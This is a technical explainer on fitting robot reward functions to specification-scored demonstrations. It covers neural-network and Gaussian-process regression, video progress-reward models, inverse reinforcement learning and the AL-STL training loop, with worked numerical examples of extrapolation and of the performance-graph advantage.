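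For two reaching tasks, Puranic and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. With d inputs, such a network has 200d + 40,601 parameters, or 42,601 for ten inputs. Five demonstrations of 50 steps, the time limit in the specification, contain 250 states, so a ten-input network would have about 170 parameters per labelled state. For a door-opening task, they used three hidden layers of 16 units each, which would have only 737 parameters with ten inputs. Five demonstrations of that task contain up to 2,500 states. Puranic and colleagues didn't compare the two network sizes on the same task.

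When a network has more parameters than labels, many different settings of the weights fit the labels perfectly. The setting that training finds depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. Large networks often still generalise well, so the extra parameters aren't necessarily harmful.

### The driving experiment

Puranic tested network regression on a simulated car that starts in the top-left corner of a map and has to reach the centre of a goal area. People drove it with a steering wheel and pedals or with a keyboard. All eight demonstrations reached the goal, but two were bad because one went through a pothole and the other left the road. The other six were good. Besides the two safety rules, the specifications required the car to reach the goal and to do so within a time limit based on the average demonstration.

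Puranic fitted the network to the 20 labelled samples around each recorded state. He gave it only the car's position and the type of terrain, because a reward over all eight components of the state is hard to plot. The terrain is either obstacle, goal, outside the workspace, or traversable, and is encoded as a one-hot label, which is four inputs of which exactly one is 1. He assumes a perception system would supply this label. Because the network doesn't receive heading or speed, it gives the same reward to a car that drives through the goal at speed as to one that stops there.

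The network had six inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, for a total of 21,101 parameters. Puranic trained it in batches for 20 epochs (passes through the data) using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The loss was the root mean squared error, which over the whole dataset has its minimum at the same weights as the mean squared error.

He reports that the predicted rewards correlate closely with the locations of the boundaries, obstacles and goal. He supports this with a plot, but does not report the error on the labels or a test on a held-out demonstration.

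The terrain type could explain most of that resemblance. Puranic's example of a true reward for this map is +10 anywhere in the goal area and −5 anywhere in a hazard. A table with one number per terrain type would reproduce it exactly, without position. A network that receives the terrain type can reproduce the outline of every obstacle, including those that no demonstration came near, as long as the average labels differ between types.

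The terrain label explains much less of the rise in reward labels along each good demonstration. Suppose the reward labels of one recording rise evenly from 0 to 1 and its last tenth is in the goal area. The average reward label is then 0.45 on the road and 0.95 in the goal, and the difference between these averages accounts for 27% of the variance. The network has to use position to fit the rest. Fitting it once without the terrain label and once without position would have shown how much each contributes.

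When all obstacles share one terrain type, a single collision can teach the network to avoid every obstacle, but mistakes spread in the same way. If the recording of the pothole collision had a positive total, which the weighting rule allows, the network could learn a positive reward for obstacles in general.

Puranic also varied the noise level and the number of samples, and plotted the resulting rewards. In the captions, "well-defined rewards" seems to refer to zero noise, and "less accurate rewards" to low noise with many samples. With zero noise, every sample coincides with the recorded state, so the number of samples makes no difference. With noise, the surrounding points get smaller labels than the recorded state, and the network has to fit different targets for nearly identical inputs. If this reading is right, the sampling made the fit worse.

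### Away from the data

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and far from its data the reward it predicts continues in a straight line. Moving from any state in a fixed direction changes the weighted sum in each first-layer unit at a constant rate, so each sum crosses zero at most once. After the last crossing, each unit's output either stays at zero or keeps changing at a constant rate. The sums in the second layer then also change at constant rates, and each can cross zero at most once more. After the last of those crossings, the reward rises or falls at a constant rate, or stays constant.

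This causes a problem with the ramp. If a car drives along a straight road from position 1 to the goal at position 10, and the labels rise by 0.081 per unit to 0.81 at the goal, the network f(x) = 0.081 · g(x) fits all ten labels exactly. But at position 20 it returns 1.62, twice the reward at the goal. Ending the episode at the goal only partly solves this, because on an open map the car can drive around the goal and keep going.

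Adding a second unit can give f(x) = 0.081 · g(x) − 0.2 · g(x − 12). The new unit outputs zero at every position up to 12, so the network still fits all ten labels exactly. At position 20 it returns 0.02 instead of 1.62. Gradient descent on the labels doesn't favour either network. The new unit is inactive on all the data, so its weights don't affect the loss and keep their starting values. This is one way random initialisation determines the reward at positions that nobody demonstrated.

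With tanh activations, the hidden units approach −1 or 1 far from the data, so the reward levels off at a constant, which may be high in one direction and low in another.

Puranic and colleagues scaled the rewards for the reaching tasks to between −1 and 1. If scaling only stretches and shifts the labels, the straight line continues past 1. They prove that multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the proof sums rewards over infinitely many steps, so it doesn't cover episodes that can end early. If a designer converts labels between 0 and 1 with the formula 2r − 1, an early label of 0.3 becomes −0.4, and each step in that part of the ramp gives a negative reward. This could encourage the robot to reach the goal sooner, but it could also encourage it to end the episode by breaking a rule.

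Clipping replaces any output above a limit with the limit, which stops the growth. With a limit of 0.81, position 20 gets a reward of 0.81, the same as the goal. The policy no longer gains by driving further away, but it also loses nothing by missing the goal.

### Overfitting and regularisation

A network overfits when it reproduces accidental patterns in its training labels that do not hold for new states. Suppose two recordings pass 0.05 units apart, and their labels there are 0.24 and 0.56 because one driver had paused earlier. A flexible network can fit both labels by making the reward rise by 0.32 over that distance. The policy will respond to this steep rise even though it has nothing to do with the task.

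The usual check is to hold back some data and measure the error on it. Here, the designer should hold back whole demonstrations. If the 20 samples around each state are split at random, nearly every test point has a close neighbour in the training set, and the error will look small even if the network has memorised the recordings. With eight demonstrations, the designer can fit the network eight times, leaving out a different one each time. This takes little compute for a network of this size, but leaving out one of only two bad demonstrations removes half of the examples of violations.

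Weight decay adds a multiple of the summed squared weights to the loss, which favours smoother functions. In the road example, the labels don't affect the inactive unit's weights, so the decay shrinks them towards zero. The network then returns about 1.62 at position 20 whatever the starting weights were. This makes the prediction more consistent, but it doesn't make it more accurate. Early stopping, which ends training when the held-out error stops falling, smooths the fit in a similar way and has a similar limitation.

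The network needs labels for positions past the goal. Demonstrations rarely supply them, but specifications sometimes can. A program can compute the distance to the nearest obstacle anywhere on the map, so it could label thousands of unvisited positions for the avoidance rule without another recording. The ramp can't be computed this way, because it represents progress that the specifications don't measure.

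The practical effect of initialisation is hard to judge. Puranic and colleagues repeated the reaching tasks with five random seeds and the same demonstrations, and the policies succeeded more than 99% of the time, so any variation in the reward did little harm there. Training an ensemble, which is a set of networks with different starting weights, would show directly where their rewards disagree.

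### Networks that estimate progress from video

The networks described so far take positions and other measured quantities as input. Many robots have only cameras, and since 2025 researchers have trained much larger networks to estimate from video how far a task has progressed. The regression and the first choice of label are similar.

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) label frame t of a successful T-frame video as t/T, which is the progress ramp without a score from a specification. Their network receives a written instruction and the video up to that frame, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and t/T. For videos that do not match the instruction, the target is 0. Two fixed, pretrained networks convert the images and text into vectors, and a smaller transformer combines these into a progress estimate. The training data were five demonstrations for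 each of 20 simulated tasks and about 356,000 trajectories from Open-X, a public collection of robot recordings.

Successful videos contain no setbacks, so Zhang and colleagues create them by playing part of a video backwards. In the reversed part, a robot that had grasped a cup appears to drop it. If a ten-frame video plays forwards to frame 6 and then backwards for three frames, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

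The predicted reward had a correlation of 0.83 with time on successful videos of 17 unseen tasks, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier model. Tests with individual components removed are more informative about overfitting. The rank correlation on the training tasks was 1.00 with or without the reversed videos. But when the network ranked a policy's failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, leaving out the reversed videos lowered the correlation with the correct order from 0.82 to 0.56. Giving the network the position of every frame raised its score on unseen demonstrations but lowered it on the policy's attempts, probably because the network could then predict progress by counting frames.

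Elapsed time is also a poor label when the length of a stage varies widely. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of folding a T-shirt in *SARM*. A fully flattened shirt can get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. They have people mark where each stage begins and ends. They then give each stage a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to the average share of the demonstration time it takes up. If the first two stages of a task take 50% and 30% of the time on average, a frame halfway through the second stage gets 0.65, however slow the demonstrator was.

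The training data were 200 demonstrations with detailed stage marks and 500 with coarse ones, with a tenth of each held out for testing. On the held-out demonstrations, SARM's mean squared error was 0.009 and ReWiND's was 0.019, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison favours SARM somewhat, since the correct answers came from its own labelling rule. In a fairer test, the models sorted 36 attempts by real robots into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM sorted 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. When trained without reversed videos, SARM had a slightly lower error on demonstrations, 0.008, but sorted fewer of the robots' attempts correctly. A low error on successful demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will recognise failure.

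Marking stages by hand for every new task takes time. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one network to recognise 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, and a second network to estimate progress using the recognised action. On ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020, against 0.036 for ReWiND trained on the same tasks. The 80% reduction in error reported in the abstract fits only the comparison with general-purpose models that had not been trained on these tasks. Fine-tuning one of those models, Robometer, reduced its error from 0.093 to 0.043, which is still higher than ReWiND's even though Robometer is about twenty times larger. After three rounds of training on their own attempts, robot policies folded crumpled shorts in 8 of 12 trials with SARM2's rewards and in 5 of 12 with the fine-tuned Robometer's.

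*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces elapsed time with labels from large multimodal models, which write a scoring guide for each task and use it to score the frames of successful, clumsy and failed attempts. These labels can stay flat or decrease. Training on 16,321 trajectories labelled this way halved the error per frame compared with training the same network on t/T. The network compares the current image with key frames from one reference demonstration, each of which has a progress value, and returns a weighted average of those values. Its output therefore stays between 0 and 1 and can't keep rising or falling along a straight line, although it can still be wrong.

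Training a reward model may not be necessary. *D&A* (2026) describes a method that only prompts a vision-language model, asking it to define complete success in words before scoring a video. The method matched or outperformed reward models that had additional training on robot data.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They annotated 1,117 videos of real robots, including many failures, and checked whether 27 models could detect when a task moved forwards or backwards. The table shows four of the models. Robometer and RoboReward are reward models trained on robot video, VLAC-Cut is a larger one whose training included failures and recoveries, and GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The last row is a control that ignores the video and uses only the elapsed time.

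| Model | Correlation with time on successful videos | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |
| Clock only | 1.00 | 0% | none reported |

The clock has the best correlation but detects nothing, so correlation with time, including the 0.83 for ReWiND, may be a poor measure of accuracy. Model size made little difference within a series. The final scores were more useful. For the best models, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for a random choice. This is accurate enough for selecting demonstrations, but training a policy requires a reward that falls when something goes wrong.

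Placing an object in the wrong spot was especially hard to detect, because the grasp, the movement and the release all look like progress. No specialised model detected more than half of these errors. If the robot can measure the object's position, the STL formula "eventually always within 0.5 of the target" gives a negative score whenever the object ends up more than 0.5 from the target.

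## Fitting the reward with a Gaussian process

Far from the labelled states, a neural network's reward depends on its activation function and sometimes on its starting weights. With a Gaussian process (GP), the designer chooses the reward in those regions before fitting. A GP starts with a probability distribution over candidate reward functions, with more probability on the kind the designer expects. The labels then shift probability towards functions that pass near them, giving a mean and a variance for the reward in every state.

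### The prior

Two functions define a GP. The prior mean m(s) is the expected reward in state s before any data, and is usually a constant such as 0. The kernel k(s, s′) is the covariance between the rewards in two states, which determines how strongly a label at one affects the prediction at the other. For the cube task, Puranic and colleagues used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel multiplied by a scale:

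k(s, s′) = σ_f² · exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance σ_f² sets how far rewards typically differ from the prior mean. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two states' rewards falls with distance. If σ_f² is 1, the kernel value is 0.61 for states one length scale apart, 0.14 for two, and 0.01 for three.

The third setting is the noise variance σ_n². The model treats each label as the true reward plus a random error with this variance. The reward labels have no random error because they come from a fixed rule, but they can contradict each other. In the earlier example of a demonstrator who paused, the same state had labels of 0.24 and 0.56. No function can give both values for one state, so the formulas below would fail without the noise term.

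### From labels to predictions

Suppose there are n labelled states with labels y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between them, and k(s) the list of kernel values between a new state s and each of them. The GP's mean and variance at s are then

μ(s) = m + k(s)ᵀ (K + σ_n²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

v(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + σ_n²I)⁻¹ k(s)

where I is the identity matrix and m is a constant prior mean. The policy usually trains on μ(s) alone.

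Two labels are enough to work through by hand. Let a state be a single number, with a label of 0.5 at s = 0 and 1.0 at s = 1. The length scale and signal variance are 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the prior mean is 0. The kernel value between the two states is e^(−0.5), or 0.607, so K + σ_n²I has 1.01 on its diagonal and 0.607 elsewhere. Multiplying its inverse by the labels gives the weights −0.156 and 1.084, so the mean is

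μ(s) = −0.156 · k(s, 0) + 1.084 · k(s, 1)

This is the sum of two bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each labelled state. The first weight is negative because the second bump contributes 1.084 × 0.607, or 0.66, at s = 0, which is more than the label there. The mean is 0.50 and 0.99 at the labelled states. The table compares the mean at other states with a straight line through the labels.

| State | GP mean | GP standard deviation | Straight line |
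|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

At s = 5 both bumps are near zero, so the GP returns its prior mean and standard deviation. The line continues at a constant slope, as a ReLU network eventually does, and predicts three times the highest label.

The formula for the variance does not include the labels. With fixed settings, the standard deviations depend only on where the labelled states are, so they would be the same if the labels were 0.5 and −100. For the state with labels of 0.24 and 0.56, the same settings give a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of only 0.07. Disagreement between labels can raise the variance only by affecting which settings are chosen.

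### Choosing the kernel settings

The usual way to choose the length scale, signal variance and noise variance is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed labels averaged over all functions in the prior. Its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ (K + σ_n²I)⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log |K + σ_n²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is low when the labels are improbable under the kernel, for example when neighbouring states have very different labels despite a long length scale. The second term is low when the kernel is so flexible that it could have produced almost any set of labels. The sum can therefore get worse as the model becomes more flexible, unlike the error on the training labels, so the designer does not have to hold back demonstrations for validation.

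For the two labels above, changing only the length scale gives these results:

| Length scale | Mean at 0.5 | Mean at 2 | Mean at 5 | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.47 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.00 | −2.13 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.25 | −1.91 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.35 | −4.54 |

With a length scale of 0.1, the reward drops to 0 halfway between the two labels, so a policy would have to pass through states with low reward to get from one to the other. With a length scale of 10, s = 5 is still close to the data, and the reward there is higher than either label. The marginal likelihood is highest for a length scale near 2, where the reward also rises past the last label before it falls. This only weakly favors 2 over 1, since the labels are only about 1.24 times as probable with a length scale of 2.

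With hundreds of labels, the choice of length scale is usually much clearer, but it is still a choice about how to fit the labels. Five recordings of a smooth ramp favour a long length scale, because the labels along each recording change slowly. The penalty at an obstacle may need a short one, since a safe state can be very close to a violating one. If a single length scale is used for both, a long one treats an isolated penalty among positive labels as noise and smooths most of it away, while a short one keeps the penalty but lets the reward fall back to the prior mean between recordings.

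### Where the prior mean sits among the labels

Returning to the prior mean makes a policy cautious only if that mean is low compared with the labels. In the example, the labels were 0.5 and 1.0 and the prior mean was 0, so unknown states had lower predicted rewards than both labelled ones. If a designer subtracts 1 from each label but keeps the prior mean at 0, the labels become −0.5 and 0. The predicted reward at s = 5 is still 0, which now equals the best label, and the posterior mean at s = 1.8 is 0.18, higher than either label.

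Puranic and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but their proof applies only if the constant is added in every state. Adding it to the labels before fitting a GP with a fixed prior mean raises the reward near the data and leaves it unchanged far from the data, which can change the optimal policy completely.

The cube task illustrates how large the effect could be. Puranic and colleagues scaled its rewards to between −3 and 3 and used a discount factor of 0.95. They list the kernel but not the prior mean. If the prior mean is 0 and the labels of a 50-step demonstration rise evenly from −3 to 3, retracing the demonstration gives a discounted return of about −22, because discounting gives the early negative rewards the most weight. An arm that leaves the demonstrated region at once gets about 0. With labels from 0 to 6 instead, retracing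 the demonstration gives about 34 and leaving still gives about 0. The trained policy placed the cube correctly in 96% of tests, so this problem either did not arise or did not matter there.

Many designers also set the prior mean by maximizing the marginal likelihood. In the two-label example this gives 0.75, the average of the labels, so an unvisited state gets a higher reward than the state labelled 0.5. With a typical ramp, unvisited states would get a higher reward than roughly the first half of every good demonstration.

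Fixing the prior mean at or below the lowest label avoids this, but it makes every undemonstrated route look as bad as the worst recorded state. A policy might then reject a shorter safe route because no one had demonstrated it. Where the specifications allow it, a prior mean that varies with the state is better. For the avoidance rule, m(s) can be strongly negative wherever the robot would be too close to an obstacle and mildly negative elsewhere. The GP then learns only the difference between the labels and m(s). This applies the avoidance rule across the whole workspace without adding labelled points.

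### Cost and inducing points

Fitting a GP exactly takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², because it requires inverting or factorising the n × n matrix K + σ_n²I. Trying different length scales or noise variances multiplies the time, since each new value requires another factorisation.

The cube task has about 250 demonstrated states, so the kernel matrix has 62,500 entries and factorising it takes a fraction of a second. For the door task, Puranic and colleagues fitted the reward to a buffer of 20 trajectories of 500 steps each. That is 10,000 states, 40 times as many, so an exact GP would need 64,000 times as much work per factorisation. One matrix in double precision would take 0.8 GB. A good workstation can handle that, but they refitted the reward in up to 25 training cycles, and they used a neural network for it. They do not say whether they chose the network to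 save computation.

The sampling method from the driving task is poorly suited to a GP because replacing each recorded state with 20 nearby samples makes the factorisation 8,000 times slower.

Each prediction takes less computation than fitting, but training the policy requires many predictions. With n labelled states, each mean takes n kernel values and each variance about n² operations. The cube policy trained for 10 million steps, so computing one mean reward per step from 250 labelled states takes 2.5 billion kernel values. With a small neural network, the computation per prediction does not grow with the number of labels.

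Sparse approximations reduce both costs by summarising the data with a smaller set of q inducing points. These are states at which the model stores a reward value, and it computes every other reward from them:

r(s) = k_u(s)ᵀ K_u⁻¹ u

Here u contains the stored values, K_u contains the kernel values between inducing points, and k_u(s) contains those between s and the inducing points. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) state that this reduces the computation from n³ to nq². With n = 10,000 states and q = 100 inducing points, the reduction is a factor of 10,000.

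The approximation is only good near inducing points. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) applied GPs to IRL, and its poster recommends using the states visited in the demonstrations as inducing points, a simple choice that often works well. For specification labels, choosing randomly from those states is risky because penalties are rare. If 50 of 10,000 labelled states are violations, 100 randomly chosen inducing points have about a 60% chance of including none of them. The designer can avoid this by always including the violating states, or by letting the inducing points move during training.

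### States with many components

The RBF kernel compares states by distance, and distance becomes less informative as states get more components. In Puranic's dissertation, one robot drives to a goal past hazards using a state with 56 components, 32 of them laser distance measurements. Suppose each component varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random states is about 112, and with a length scale of 1 their kernel value is e^(−56), which is effectively zero. New states then have almost no correlation with the labelled ones, so the GP returns its prior mean almost everywhere.

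A length scale of 7.5 raises the typical kernel value to 0.37. But two states that differ by a full standard deviation in one component, such as the distance to a hazard, then have a kernel value of 0.99, so the model predicts nearly the same reward for both, even though one may be safe and the other not.

Real measurements are rarely independent, so this calculation overestimates the problem. Neighbouring laser beams usually hit the same object, and the states a robot visits vary in far fewer than 56 ways. Puranic did not test GPs on this task or on another in which a robot closes a drawer and the state has 57 components. He describes the size of the drawer task's state as a challenge for reward models and uses neural networks for both tasks.

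One remedy is a separate length scale for each component. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) use the kernel

k(f, f′) = β · exp(−½ [λ₁(f₁ − f₁′)² + λ₂(f₂ − f₂′)² + …])

where f₁, f₂ and so on are features of the state, and each weight λ says how much a feature matters. (They also add a small noise term to the inputs.) A weight of 0 removes a feature altogether. They learn the weights with a penalty of log(λ + 1) on each, which favours solutions where most weights are close to 0. This helps if the labels show which features matter. Five demonstrations may not, because many of the 56 components change together as the robot approaches the goal, and the marginal likelihood could credit any of them with the rise in reward.

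Giving the GP fewer inputs is simpler. The specifications for the hazard task depend on the smallest distances to the goal and to a hazard, so a program could compute both from the laser measurements. On the cube task, though, the inputs must also include the gripper's position, or the GP cannot represent the ramp during the reach.

### Rewards inferred from choices

Levine and colleagues' method, GPIRL, has the same prior but no reward labels. It treats the rewards as unknown quantities that reveal themselves only through the demonstrator's choices. The model of those choices comes from maximum-entropy IRL:

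P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the total discounted value of taking action a and then continuing under the same model, and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions. The demonstrator is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones.

The algorithm starts with a guess for the rewards u at the inducing points. It computes the reward in every state from them, solves the decision problem to obtain Q and V, and calculates how probable the demonstrated actions are. It then changes u and the kernel settings to increase the objective, which Levine and colleagues write as the sum of two parts:

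log P(demonstrations | r) + log P(u, θ)

where θ stands for the kernel settings. The first part favours rewards that explain the choices. The second is the GP's own likelihood, which favours rewards that are smooth and close to the prior mean.

The smallest case has one decision between two end states, A and B, whose rewards have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1. If the demonstrator chooses A once, the most probable rewards are 0.34 for A and −0.34 for B. After ten choices of A, they are 1.06 and −1.06. The choices show only which state is better and how consistently the demonstrator prefers it, so the specific reward values also depend on the prior. With labels, the same GP would learn a value for A directly, and seeing the label ten times would only make that value more certain.

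Another advantage of labels with Gaussian noise is that the posterior has an exact formula. When the data are demonstrations instead, the probability of a choice depends on Q and V, which are complicated functions of all the rewards, so averaging over the possible reward functions has no exact solution. Levine and colleagues therefore use the GP's mean as the reward and ignore the variance.

Unlike regression on labels, GPIRL checks whether an agent with the fitted reward would act like the demonstrator. This requires solving a decision problem at every step, which in turn requires the transition function. GPIRL also treats every choice as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted, so if a driver goes through a pothole, it raises the reward there or on the road beyond it.

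In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) instead model each choice as a comparison. The probability that the demonstrator prefers action a to action b depends on the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), divided by a noise level. They also study the case where the demonstrator's action is known in every state of a finite world. The most probable reward is the one closest to the prior mean under which those actions are optimal. Finding it is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. The prior mean matters even more here than with labels, because a prior mean of 0 everywhere yields the uninformative reward of 0 everywhere.

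*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (Li and Burdick, 2017) avoids solving the decision problem repeatedly by placing the GP on the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the state, f(s) = r(s) + γV(s). V(s) is the highest expected f at the next state that any one action can achieve, so subtracting γV(s) from f(s) gives the reward. If f is 5.0 in the current state, the best action leads to a state where f is 5.2, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 5.0 − 0.9 × 5.2, or 0.32. Any function f corresponds to a consistent pair of rewards and values, so the algorithm only has to find the f that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. It still needs a transition model, but only around the states it has data on.

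### Continuous actions

With continuous states and actions, the main difficulty is comparing the demonstrated actions with all the alternatives. Computing this exactly requires a complete policy, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of state components. Levine and Koltun compare each demonstration only with small variations of itself. They approximate the total reward near the demonstrated actions by a quadratic function with slope g and curvature matrix H, which gives the log-likelihood

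½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action values in the demonstration. H is negative definite at a peak, so the first term is a penalty that grows with the slope. The second term favours sharp peaks. A reward function therefore scores well if each demonstration lies near the top of a steep hill.

In one dimension, if the total reward is −(c/2)(a − a*)², the likelihood is a normal distribution around the best action a* with variance 1/c. If the demonstrator misses a* by 0.5, the most likely value of c is 4. A larger c would make a miss of this size less probable, and a smaller c would make the reward depend so little on the action that the probability would be spread over a wider range of actions.

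The demonstrator only has to be locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes each turn perfectly but chooses a poor route. But this means their method ignores the information in a well-chosen route. It also needs the features to change smoothly, so a terrain type that jumps from "road" to "obstacle" would be a poor input.

They tested the GP version on people driving a simulated car with continuous steering, throttle and brakes, using sixteen 13-second examples. The features were speed, distance from the lane centres and position relative to other cars. For the aggressive style, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h in held-out human drives. For the evasive style, the speeds were 150.1 and 149.5 km/h. The match was worse for tailgating, at 97.5 and 115.3 km/h, although the car did spend most of its time behind others.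 A reward that mainly favours being behind another car gives the driver little reason to follow a faster one.

### Stacked Gaussian processes

A kernel based on distance fails when similar states have different rewards. Jin and colleagues use a grid called binary world, where each cell has a red or blue dot. A cell's reward is +1 if its 3 × 3 neighbourhood contains four blue dots, −1 if it contains five, and 0 otherwise. The input is the list of the neighbourhood's nine colours.

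Changing one red dot to blue can change the reward from +1 to −1. With colours coded as 0 and 1 and a length scale of 1, the kernel value for the two states is 0.61. Two neighbourhoods with four blue dots each have the same reward but can differ in eight places, which gives a kernel value of 0.02. The kernel value can therefore be higher for states with opposite rewards than for states with the same reward. Giving each dot its own length scale does not help, because all nine dots matter equally.

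Jin and colleagues put a second GP in front of the first. The new GP maps the nine colours to a few hidden features, and the original GP maps those features to the reward. If a hidden feature represents the number of blue dots, all neighbourhoods with four blue dots end up close together and an RBF kernel works again. After training on 128 demonstrations, the hidden features separated states with different rewards into clusters. Ordinary GPIRL did reasonably well in the world where it had demonstrations, but much worse than the stacked model in a new world.

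Stacking GPs makes exact inference impossible even if the designer supplies reward labels, because the first GP's outputs appear inside the second's kernel matrix. Jin and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. To predict rewards in new states, they replace the hidden features with single best estimates, which is faster but discards most of the uncertainty the two layers were meant to represent. A designer who already knows that the number of blue dots matters could supply it as an input and use one ordinary GP.

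## Refitting the reward while the policy trains

A reward fitted only to demonstrations does not change as the policy trains. The policy reaches states that no demonstration contains, and a program can score its attempts against the specifications just as it scored the demonstrations. Puranic and colleagues use these new scores in AL-STL (apprenticeship learning with STL), which alternates between training a policy on the learned reward and refitting the reward to the policy's better attempts. They refit the reward because a fixed one may never lead the policy to behaviour better than the demonstrations.

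### One training cycle

AL-STL keeps two sets of trajectories. The frontier contains the trajectories that supply the reward labels, and the candidate set contains the current policy's latest attempts. Each cycle has six steps:

1. Score the frontier against the specifications, weight the specifications with PeGLearn, label the states and fit the reward model. In the first cycle, the frontier contains only the demonstrations.
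2. Train the policy on this reward, with performance-graph advantage (PGA) as an additional objective.
3. Run the policy several times and put the trajectories in an empty candidate set.
4. Compute the PGA of each trajectory.
5. Update the frontier by comparing the two sets.
6. Start again, unless the cycles have run out or the two sets have nearly equal scores.

In most of the robot experiments each set held five trajectories. For the door task, each held 20.

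A trajectory's PGA depends only on its robustness scores, so refitting the reward does not change it. An error in the reward model can train the policy toward bad trajectories, but it cannot raise their PGA.

Refitting can leave old rewards in use. For the arm tasks, Puranic and colleagues trained the policies with SAC and TQC, two reinforcement learning algorithms that store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If each stored step keeps its original reward, the buffer soon contains rewards from several models. The door task had a new cycle every 200,000 steps, so a buffer of a million steps could mix rewards from five cycles. He, Romero-Cano and colleagues (2026) use a buffer of that size for similar arm tasks in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition*. Recomputing each reward with the latest model would avoid this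 mixing, but Puranic and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

### Performance-graph advantage

For a trajectory τ with robustness scores ρ₁ to ρₙ under n specifications,

PGA(τ) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ) − λ · (sum of |ρᵢ − ρⱼ| over all pairs i < j)

The constant λ (0 ≤ λ < 1) sets the size of the penalty for uneven scores. PGA is named after PeGLearn's performance graph, whose arrows are weighted by the differences between scores. If every specification's score lies between −Δ and Δ, the highest possible PGA is nΔ, reached only when every score is Δ.

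Puranic and colleagues motivate the penalty with two trajectories that score (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1). Both sums are 4, but the pairwise differences add up to 6 for the first and 2 for the second. The PGAs are therefore 4 − 6λ and 4 − 2λ, so the second, more balanced trajectory has the higher PGA for any positive λ.

They also explain why minimising the differences alone would not work. A trajectory that scores (−1, −1, −1) fails all three specifications but has no differences, while one that scores (−1, 2, −1) satisfies one specification but has differences totalling 6. An agent that only minimised differences would favour failing all three specifications, an outcome they call undesirable.

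Adding the sum of the scores fixes this only if λ is small enough. The PGA is 0 − 6λ for (−1, 2, −1) and −3 for (−1, −1, −1), so the trajectory that fails everything still gets the higher value when λ is above 0.5. With λ = 0.9, which Puranic and colleagues used for reaching and for placing the cube, the values would be −5.4 and −3.

Sorting the scores gives the general condition. The k-th lowest score is at least as high as k − 1 others and no higher than the remaining n − k. It therefore enters the sum of differences k − 1 times with a plus sign and n − k times with a minus sign. Writing ρ₍ₖ₎ for the k-th lowest score,

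PGA = sum over k of [1 − λ(2k − n − 1)] · ρ₍ₖ₎

The multiplier falls from 1 + λ(n − 1) for the lowest score to 1 − λ(n − 1) for the highest. If the last multiplier is negative, improving the best score lowers the PGA. Every improvement therefore raises the PGA exactly when

λ < 1/(n − 1)

The limit is 0.5 for three specifications, 0.25 for five and 0.11 for ten. The whole range that Puranic and colleagues allow is safe only with two specifications. Dividing the penalty by n − 1 would make the same range safe for any number of specifications.

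When λ is above 0 and below this limit, PGA is a generalised Gini welfare function, a type of function that economists developed to measure inequality. Such a function sorts the scores and gives larger weights to lower ones. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that positive weights make it consistent with Pareto dominance: a result gets a higher value if it is better on one score and no worse on the others. Minimising inequality alone does not guarantee this, as *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) points out for the Gini index, a normalised average of pairwise differences.

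The reported values of λ are all at or below the limit. Reaching and cube placing have two specifications each, so their λ of 0.9 is below the limit of 1. Their PGA is 1.9 times the lower score plus 0.1 times the higher one, which is close to twice the robustness of the two formulas joined with "and". For the door task, Puranic and colleagues listed two specifications in 2023 and Puranic's dissertation lists three, but the λ of 0.3 is low enough for either number. The drawer task has three specifications and a λ of 0.5, which is exactly at the limit. The multipliers are then 2, 1 and 0, so raising the highest score doesn't change the PGA. The navigation task also has three specifications, and its λ is no higher than 0.5.

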